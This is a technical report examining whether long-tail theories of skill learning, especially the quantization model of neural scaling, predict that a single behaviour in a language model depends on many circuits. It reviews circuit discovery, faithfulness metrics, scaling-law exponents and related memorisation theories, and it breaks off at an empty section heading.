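# Do long-tail models of skill predict many circuits per behaviour? Quanta, gradient clusters and the evidence

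## Circuits, behaviours and the question of how many mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the work on language models is about circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, usually a small one, that reproduces most of the network's performance on a task when everything else is disabled. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that one is enough. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns a very long list of discrete skills, called quanta, most of which are rarely used. If language models work this way, a behaviour with a single name, such as adding numbers, might be a collection of separate, loosely related mechanisms. A circuit found on a narrow set of prompts would then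 explain only a small part of the behaviour.

### Prediction, loss and scaling

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

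Loss is measured in bits when logarithms are to base 2 and in nats when they are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A token given a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. The mean loss is the average over all positions in a large body of text, and training is the process of reducing it. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss in nats and carries the same information. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it as a common yardstick between AI developers.

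A network's parameters are the numbers that determine its computation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has about 124 million of them. The gradient of the loss on one token lists, for each parameter, the rate at which that loss would change if only that parameter moved slightly. This list gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. A training step averages the gradients over many tokens and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. When the gradients of two tokens point in nearly the same direction, one small change to the parameters improves both predictions. This is only a hint that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

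Mean loss falls with scale in a strikingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models and found that, where the number of parameters N was the limiting factor, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076

Here N_c is a constant of the fit. The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. They found the same form, with an exponent of about 0.095, when the amount of training data was the limit. Later versions often add a constant below which the loss cannot fall. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on six models of Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. The seventh and largest model did not fit the curve. The textbook *From Approximation to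 Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local empirical fit, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

Average loss could fall smoothly with model size in different ways. Every ability might improve a little with each increase in size, or thousands of separate abilities might appear one after another, each too small to produce a visible step in the average. The quantization model proposes the second, and so connects the shape of loss curves to what researchers should expect to find inside a model.

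### How researchers find a circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are made of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at a single position. Every component reads from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. A circuit is a subgraph of that graph.

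Indirect object identification (IOI) is among the most studied examples. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit responsible in GPT-2 small, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the difference between two logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. In this example, the difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

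The circuit they described contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that this name has already occurred. A second group carries that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the last group, the name-mover heads, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the other name instead and copy it to the output. Other heads support these steps, and a few lower the score of the right answer, perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes.

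Wang and colleagues traced all this backwards from the output, largely by hand. Later methods automate the search. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the procedure that most of them share:

1. Assemble a set of prompts that represents the task.
2. For each prompt, score every edge by how much the output changes when that edge loses its normal content, or by a cheaper estimate of this change from gradients.
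3. Average the scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that still reaches a target level of performance, generally 80 per cent or more, with all other edges disabled.

Disabling a component or an edge is called ablation. The crudest method is to set the output to zero, but later components may depend on its usual average value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced each output with its mean over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. A head's output could then still indicate that a name was due, but not which one. Another method inserts the output that the component produces on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name.

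The standard score for the result is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

In this formula, m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. Values above 1 occur when the ablated parts were lowering the full model's performance, and negative values occur when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues reported a score 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of it.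 The formula gives the same figure if the fully ablated model scores zero.

These numbers are easy to over-interpret. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) re-examined several published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift the score a good deal. A faithful circuit is also not necessarily a full explanation. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the right answer. A researcher who finds only one will measure high faithfulness and miss the other.

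Ablating all the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Even after eight of these backup heads were added to the circuit, removing some sets of heads still left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference. So the model had further resources for the task that the circuit did not include.

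### Induction, a mechanism that ignores content

Induction is far more general than the IOI circuit, which handles a particular sentence pattern. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, induction predicts B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a pair of attention heads in different layers does this. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position information about the preceding token, so the position holding B also carries the information "preceded by A". When A recurs, the later head, which is the induction head proper, attends to the position carrying that information and raises the probability of B.

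The procedure does not depend on what A and B are. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases do not help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. A two-head circuit of this sort can work on an enormous variety of texts, which makes it the natural counterexample to the idea that broad behaviours must have many mechanisms.

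Copying from earlier in the text is a less tidy counterexample in larger models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads that copy whole words by meaning, separate from those that copy token by token. The token-level heads are vital for reproducing nonsense strings, while the word-level heads also contribute to translation. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Copying thus involves at least two mechanisms, but they handle different kinds of copying, and there is no need for a separate mechanism for each subject matter.

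### What can happen when the prompts get broader

In this literature, a behaviour is whatever people name and test with a set of prompts. As Rai and colleagues point out, the task has no formal specification beyond that set, and a model may not treat everything under one human label in the same way. The IOI templates are a narrow sample of the IOI task. Wang and colleagues tried passages with an extra sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice before the model answered. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent on the original templates. The heads that suppress the repeated name attended to both repetitions, which the circuit analysis had not covered.

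Suppose a researcher has a circuit for one set of prompts and adds others, such as sentences with three people or in the passive voice. The old circuit may stay faithful on the new prompts, as one would expect for induction. It may need extra components for the harder cases, added to a core that all the prompts share. Or the new prompts may depend on a different circuit, with the old one nearly useless on them. This report uses *circuit multiplicity* to mean that one behaviour depends on several distinct mechanisms, each handling some of its prompts.

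The usual circuit search averages the edge scores over all prompts before selecting any edges, so it always returns one subgraph. A larger subgraph may be a single extended mechanism or two unrelated ones, and high faithfulness on the combined set of prompts is compatible with both. A transfer test is more informative because it finds a circuit on each set of prompts separately, then measures how faithful each circuit is on the other set. Several groups have varied the prompts of a single task in this way, with mixed results.

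### Three counts that are easy to confuse

*Components per circuit.* The IOI circuit's 26 heads carry out one algorithm together, so 26 measures the circuit's size rather than the number of mechanisms. The figure also depends on whether researchers count heads or edges, and on how much performance they require the circuit to preserve. Many components may do the same job. Experiments in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) indicate that ordinary transformers spread copying across many heads. A component can also contribute to more than one behaviour. For example, the IOI circuit contains induction heads, which help it locate the repeated name.

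The number of *circuits per behaviour* is the count that bears on multiplicity, but counting subgraphs will overstate it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated searches on a copying task return different subgraphs that perform the same computation. Different edges are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the circuits also fail to transfer. The field also has no agreed formal definition of "mechanism". In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word broadly for the organisation of activations and transformations that produces a behaviour, and treat a circuit as one way to describe it.

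A single prediction can draw on several mechanisms. To predict "Mary", GPT-2 small has to predict both that a person's name is likely to come next and which name it should be. The logit difference between the two names doesn't measure the first of these, because anything that raises both names' scores equally cancels out. This may partly explain why the model almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one, yet gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent. The loss on that token depends on the probability of the right name, and the IOI circuit accounts for only some of what determines that probability.

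When studying single predictions, researchers often use finer units than whole heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the numbers passing between its components, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature. It is active on few inputs and often, but not always, matches something a person can name.

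The number of mechanisms per token and the number of circuits per behaviour can vary independently. A model might have two ways of adding, one for small numbers and one for large, with each answer depending on only one of them. That would be multiplicity, and a circuit found using small sums would fail on large ones. Another model might combine five mechanisms in every sum. One circuit containing all five would then cover the whole behaviour, however varied the prompts.

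## The quantization model of neural scaling

The quantization model starts by assuming that each prediction depends on at most one mechanism. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but they suspected that it is false for most tokens in ordinary text.

The mechanisms in this model are quanta, indivisible units that may be stored facts, algorithms or other basic skills. For example, a network needs some way of adding to continue "2534 + 7261 =", since memorising every possible sum would be very inefficient. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. It is unrelated to storing a network's parameters at low precision, which engineers also call quantization.

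### Three hypotheses

The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of separate quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, so a larger network, or one with more data, simply gets further down the same list.
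3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

Under the first hypothesis, a network can be described by a string of yes-or-no entries, one per quantum. Under the second, a single number n is enough, because a network with n quanta must have the first n on the list. The second hypothesis also implies that the mechanisms of a small network should recur in a larger one trained on the same data, so a circuit found in the small network would be worth looking for in the larger one.

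The third hypothesis determines how much loss remains after a model has learned n quanta. Without it, the loss would still fall as n grew, but not necessarily as a power law. For instance, if each quantum were used half as often as the one before, the remaining loss would halve with every quantum learned, and learning a few dozen quanta would remove nearly all of it.

### From use frequencies to a loss curve

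Let p_k be the use frequency of the quantum with rank k. The third hypothesis gives it the form

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks from 1 upwards. Dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to one. Now suppose that, on the tokens that use a given quantum, the average loss is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network with the first n quanta has a mean loss of

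L(n) = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since all the frequencies add up to one, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The last bracket is the share of tokens that depend on a quantum the network has not learned. For large n, an integral is a good approximation to the sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α / α, so

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

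As n grows without limit, the loss approaches a. Writing L∞ for this floor gives the central result of the model:

L(n) − L∞ ∝ n^−α

The exponent is α here, although single frequencies fall with exponent α+1, because the loss depends on all the quanta beyond rank n together.

Small values of α give the distribution of quanta a very long tail. For α = 0.083, which the exponent measured on the Pythia models would imply, the most common quantum would affect about 8 per cent of tokens and the first thousand together about 46 per cent. The quanta beyond the first million would still account for about 30 per cent of tokens. Halving the reducible loss, L(n) − L∞, would take about 4,200 times as many quanta, compared with fewer than six times as many for α = 0.4.

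The derivation assumes that every quantum saves the same amount of loss each time it is used. Michaud and colleagues also worked out two alternatives. In one, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, so the saving per use is constant and the result is again a pure power law. In the other, a network without the quantum can only guess a token according to its overall frequency, while a network with it predicts perfectly. Rare quanta then save more per use, because rare tokens are harder to guess, and the reducible loss gains an extra term proportional to n^−α · log n.

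They describe this as a small correction, negligible for very large n. For a heavy tail, however, it is negligible only when n is enormous. With α = 0.083 and a million quanta learned, the formula gives a loss curve with a local exponent of only about 0.048, so reading α directly off the curve would give little more than half the true value.

### Parameters, data and training steps

No one can count the quanta in a language model, so the relation between loss and n cannot be tested directly. Researchers can vary the number of parameters N, training examples D and training steps S, but relating each of these to n requires a further assumption.

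For parameters, the assumption is that every quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and substituting this for n gives

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^−α

If all quanta were the same size, an isolated fact would take up as much space as a general procedure for addition, which seems unlikely. If their sizes vary but are unrelated to rarity, the exponent stays the same, because only the average size matters. If rarer quanta tended to need more parameters, the loss would fall more slowly than N^−α.

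For data, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum once its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. (In an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, one example was enough.) A set of D examples contains about D · p_k that use quantum k. The last quantum the network can learn is therefore the one for which D · p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), it follows that

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and so L(D) − L∞ ∝ D^−α/(α+1)

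Returns diminish faster for data than for parameters. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta a model learns takes twice as many parameters but about 2.6 times as much data, because each further quantum is rarer than the last.

This argument fits training that passes over a fixed dataset many times, where the dataset's contents limit what the network can learn. Large language models have more often seen most of their text only once, so the speed of learning may matter more for them. The assumption here is that the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. A quantum used by half as many tokens contributes about half as much to the average gradient, so it plausibly takes about twice as long to learn. If the first quantum takes T steps, the nth takes T · n^(α+1). After S steps the network has learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and the exponent is again α/(α+1).

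The model therefore predicts how two measurable exponents are related. If the loss falls as N^(−α) in parameters, it should fall more slowly in data, as D^(−α/(α+1)). The difference is easier to detect when α is large. A parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of about 0.25, but Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies 0.077 for data or steps, and few scaling studies are precise enough to separate those two values.

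### Multitask sparse parity

To see whether networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset for which they knew the full list of quanta. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. In sparse parity, a network receives a long string of bits and has to give the parity of a few of them, always in the same positions, without being told which positions matter. The multitask version combines many such problems, each with its own positions, and extra control bits at the start of the input indicate which problem to solve.

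A small case with three subtasks and eight task bits might have this input:

0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0

The second control bit is on, so the network must solve subtask 2. Suppose subtask 2 uses positions 2 and 7. Both of those task bits are 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. If the first control bit were on instead, and subtask 1 used positions 1 and 3, the same task bits would give 1 + 0, which is odd, so the answer would be 1.

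Parity suits the purpose because, when the bits are random, someone who knows all but one of the relevant bits can still only guess the answer. Solving one subtask also doesn't reveal which positions matter in another. The subtasks are therefore close to what the first hypothesis requires.

The main experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, with three relevant positions per subtask. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of all examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer. To study scaling with parameters, the researchers varied the width of that layer from 10 to 500 neurons. To study scaling with data, they kept a wide network and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, stopping each run where the mean test loss was lowest.

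The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. Similarly, networks succeeded at a subtask only above a certain amount of data or number of parameters. They learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Yet the mean loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law, because it averaged over hundreds of separate drops.

The parameter curves were noisier than the data curves. The researchers thought that a network's random starting values might partly determine which subtasks it learns. All the data runs used the same network size and random seed, so they could not show this effect. If the effect is real, the second hypothesis is only approximately true even here, since two networks of the same size could learn somewhat different quanta.

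The experiment shows that many abrupt scaling curves can combine into a smooth scaling law. It cannot show that text has the same structure, because the researchers built the discrete subtasks and the power law into the data.

### Where the toy networks departed from the theory

Even on this dataset, the exponents differed from the theory's predictions. The time to learn a subtask, measured as the number of steps until its test loss fell below 0.1 bits, scaled as p^−0.81 rather than p^−1. Rare subtasks took longer than common ones, but by less than the theory requires. As a result, the loss fell faster with training than predicted, with a step exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

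The learning times explain only part of that gap. Replacing p^−1 with p^−0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the rest. The theory assumes infinitely many quanta, but the dataset had 500 subtasks, so the remaining loss must reach zero once all 500 are learned and therefore falls faster than n^−0.4. After ten subtasks, the local exponent is already about 0.5.

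But a finite list should also steepen the parameter curves, most of all when α is small. When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α, they found a parameter exponent below α for small α and above it for large α. They suggested that a network's size affects how well it trains as well as how much it can hold.

The data exponents were also too high, substantially so for small α. The researchers traced this to stopping each run at its lowest mean loss, often before the network had learned all the subtasks it would learn. The total number of subtasks a network eventually learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the threshold assumption implies. So the threshold assumption held up well, even though the loss exponent derived from it did not.

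### Exponents in language models

Language models are the harder test because no one designed their data to satisfy the hypotheses. Michaud and colleagues judged the published exponents for several kinds of network too messy to settle the question, though most measurements from one early set of experiments had a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as the quantization model predicts.

The best-known law for language models pointed the same way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted the formula

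L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss floor, A and B are constants, and the data exponent β can take any value. The fitted exponents were 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The quantization model would predict 0.253 for data, which is closer to the fitted value than the 0.339 that equal exponents would give.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) removed that support in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They got 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. The original team later confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best solution.

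The quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. The corrected exponents are in the opposite order, though the difference between them is within statistical error. The size of the data exponent is a bigger problem. Given a parameter exponent of 0.348, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, and the measured value is about five standard errors higher. Equal exponents would fit these data well.

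A related model, the Domino model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), predicts equal exponents for steps and parameters. It assumes that a network learns skills one after another, rather than all at once at different speeds. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the number of parameters, so both exponents equal α. The paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling, but it shows that a theory can keep a power-law distribution of discrete skills and still predict a different step exponent by changing the assumption about learning time.

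A further difficulty is the formula itself. Because it adds separate terms for parameters and data, it implies that more data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on a published collection of 404 training runs called Farseer. They found an interaction across the whole range: increasing parameters and data together generally lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a further power k:

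L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When data is plentiful, the loss in this formula falls with parameters at a rate of k times α. When parameters are plentiful, it falls with data at a rate of k times β. These products are the numbers to compare with the quantization model's predictions. On Farseer they are about 0.13 for parameters and 0.16 for data, again the reverse of the order the model predicts. On SK-Grid, a second collection of 134 runs, which the researchers trained themselves, they are about 0.23 and 0.20, close to the model's prediction.

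| Source of the fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent implied by the quantization model | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

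Every measured data exponent in the table is higher than the quantization model implies, some slightly and others by a lot. The step exponents from training curves are lower than implied. On individual Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured step exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, where the quantization model implies 0.077.

Such comparisons probably don't deserve much weight. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed that very different constants can fit the same training runs almost equally well. For each of four published collections of runs, including the Chinchilla points recovered in 2024, they started with the solution from a standard fitting procedure and searched for others that fitted at least as well. When they extrapolated these alternatives to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given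 loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Imperfect optimisation caused some of that spread, but some would remain even with a perfect optimiser. In an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1 per cent of the best possible differed by a factor of about 75. The standard errors of 0.02 on the refitted Chinchilla exponents may therefore be too small. Videau and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their own formula, where a change in the power k can partly offset a change in the loss floor E.

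### Parameters and data together

In the original quantization model, parameters and data are two independent limits. A network learns as many quanta as its capacity or its data allows, whichever is fewer, so extra parameters don't help when data is the limit. But as Michaud and colleagues acknowledged, larger networks in practice learn more from the same number of examples, so developers can partly make up for scarce data with a bigger model.

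A later version of the model allows for this by making the two limits blend gradually. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested it in the form

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of different tokens in the training set, however often the network sees them. If data is unlimited, the exponent for parameters is α. If parameters are unlimited, the exponent for data is α/(1+α). Both match the original derivations. In between, more parameters always help, and they help more when there is more data to learn from.

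The experiment covered five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens of web text. Each model trained on its dataset many times over, which is the situation the threshold argument describes. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations to keep the larger models from memorising the text. The penalty for having less data grew with model size, whereas the additive Chinchilla formula makes it the same for every size.

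They compared four laws, including a seven-constant law for repeated data from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) and SoftQ, their own extension of the quanta law, which has one more constant to control how sharply the two limits blend. They fitted the laws to all 20 results, then to the three smaller datasets alone to predict results for the fourth, and finally to an independent set of results from *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). The typical (root-mean-square) errors in predicted loss were as follows.

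| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicting the 400-million-token results | Results of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law had the fewest constants, yet its error was about half that of the Chinchilla formula on the first two tests. This is the best quantitative result for the quantization model so far, at least for small models and repeated data. It is weaker evidence for discrete skills than it may appear, because any theory in which parameters and data limit the same underlying quantity would have an advantage over a formula that adds a separate term for each.

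The experiment also did not test the relation between the exponents separately, because both the quanta law and SoftQ assume the α/(1+α) relation. The formula of Videau and colleagues has the same general shape but lets the two exponents vary independently. The relation roughly held on one of their two collections and failed on the other.

The fitted values of α are also hard to reconcile with the theory, in which α describes how often each skill is needed in the data. For the quanta law, Xu and colleagues obtained 0.135 on their own results and 0.496 on those of Kim and colleagues, although both sets of models were trained on the same source of web text. The fitted loss floors also differed, at 0.23 and 2.32 respectively. Differences in training method could matter, but with so few results over such a narrow range, it is difficult to tell a low floor with a small exponent from a high floor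 with a large one, so a close fit to the loss can leave the length of the tail almost undetermined.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to falsify

In his essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (January 2026), Michaud conceded that no clean experiment could yet show the hypothesis to be false. The main difficulty is that nobody has a list of the quanta of language. In multitask sparse parity, the researchers defined the subtasks themselves, so they could check which ones a network had learned, how often each occurred and whether the network learned them in the predicted order. For text, they have to infer α from the loss curve that α is supposed to explain.

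The relation between the exponents does not provide a way out of this circle, because a failed prediction has too many possible causes. The three hypotheses alone do not imply anything about parameters or data. The predictions also depend on equal capacity, a fixed threshold and learning times proportional to 1/p, and a defender can give up any of these assumptions and keep the quanta. This defence is convenient, but the parity experiment shows that it is also reasonable. The data in that experiment did consist of discrete subtasks with power-law frequencies, and the step exponent was still more than 50% larger than predicted. An error of similar size in a language model would therefore not be decisive evidence against the hypothesis.

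Losses on individual tokens test the hypothesis no more strictly than average losses do. One can attribute a sudden drop in a token's loss at some model size to a single quantum, and a gradual decline to many quanta, each learned at a different size. With enough quanta per token, almost any smooth curve is possible. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they granted that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also raised the possibility that larger networks learn different things instead of adding to what smaller ones know, which would contradict the second hypothesis.

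Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used the quantization model to argue that a network architecture able to express more kinds of computation should have a lower loss at every size. They left comparing the resulting scaling laws with real language models to future work, and suggested starting with controlled settings.

A decisive test would need to identify quanta without using the loss curve. Researchers could then measure how often predicting text requires each quantum, compare those frequencies with the α that scaling implies, and check whether larger networks keep the quanta of smaller ones. Grouping tokens by their gradients was a first attempt to identify quanta this way.

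## Other long-tail models and what they count

A power-law loss curve does not require quanta. Some other theories derive one from a long list of rare items, which range from kinds of input to mathematical functions. Few of these items would have to appear as separate mechanisms inside a network. One well-known theory derives the curve without such a list.

### A table of memorised items

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power of the amount of data. The inputs in this toy model are separate items, such as words, each with a fixed label. The learner stores every labelled item it meets. When an item comes up again it recalls the label, and when an item is new it makes an error. If item i has frequency θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

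E_n = Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n

In each term, θ_i is the chance that item i comes next, and (1 − θ_i)^n is the chance that it was absent from all n examples. Items much more common than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the error, because the learner has nearly always seen them. If the frequencies fall with rank as i^−(α+1), the error falls as n^−β, with β = α/(1+α). Michaud and colleagues later derived the same data exponent for quanta.

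This result depends on the heavy tail. With m equally common items, the error shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than in large networks. Hutter also tried the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but with more data the error fell faster than the fitted curve because a finite text has a finite number of distinct words.

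Each item has its own place in the tail, but a single procedure, looking up a stored label, handles them all, however many there are. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, mainly because real networks generalise to inputs they have not seen. The analysis would nearly carry over if all inputs could be divided in advance into groups of similar cases, but Hutter thought it more plausible that the right division depends on the data and how much of it there is.

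### Rare subpopulations

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses groups of this kind to explain why image classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly, including odd and mislabelled examples. In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations with long-tailed frequencies. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. A learner may be unable to classify members of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one of them.

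In a dataset of n images, some subpopulations occur exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, remembering its one example will probably help with future images. If it is far rarer, remembering the example is nearly useless. The learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so the best policy is to memorise it either way. Feldman counts an example's label as memorised when the learner usually gets it right after training with that example and usually gets it wrong after training without it.

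The theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single-occurrence examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of an item that occurs exactly once in the dataset. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 items, frequencies proportional to 1/rank and 50,000 samples. In that case, each unfitted example raises the error rate by about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the samples are items that occur only once. A learner that fits none of them loses around 7 percentage points of accuracy.

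Some of the evidence came from training methods with privacy guarantees strong enough to prevent a model from memorising individual labels. On a dataset of house-number photographs, one such method reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 per cent for the same model without the guarantee. Privacy methods also lower accuracy in other ways, so the gap probably overstates how much memorisation helps. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and language supported the theory.

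Feldman's model counts groups of inputs, called subpopulations. These depend partly on the learner's representation, so they need not match human categories. The learner also need not have a separate mechanism for each one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, fits the theory well and makes the same comparison for every subpopulation. Memorised examples may also work together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a learner handle new combinations of them.

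### Texts that need several skills

The combination of skills is central to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023). The paper represents language as a graph that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. For example, if a text says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader must resolve a pronoun, understand causation and know something about demonstrations to work out who "they" are.

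In the basic model, every text requires exactly k skills, drawn at random. Multiple-choice questions test whether a language model has understood the text, and its competence on a skill is its success rate on texts that need that skill. Competence is therefore a fraction, unlike a quantum, which a network either has or lacks. By design, a wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if only one caused the error.

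Arora and Goyal take the Chinchilla scaling law as given and do not explain why loss follows a power law. They assume that errors on the questions track the model's avoidable loss, and ask how competence must improve. Because the graph is random, errors on the text for a few skills also affect other skills, which limits how many skills can have a high error rate. Their main result is that when a model's avoidable loss halves, which takes roughly ten times the parameters and data, its guaranteed competence on pairs of skills is at least what it previously was on single skills. Another halving extends the guarantee to sets of four.

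A list of 10,000 skills yields about 400 trillion sets of four, so a model that is competent on even a tenth of these sets must handle many that never occurred in its training data. A very long tail of kinds of text could therefore come from a much shorter list of skills. The argument doesn't need the skills to have power-law frequencies, since it also works when all are equally common. It doesn't specify the skills or how a network implements them, so one mechanism could serve several skills, or one skill could depend on several mechanisms.

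### Modes that cover every input

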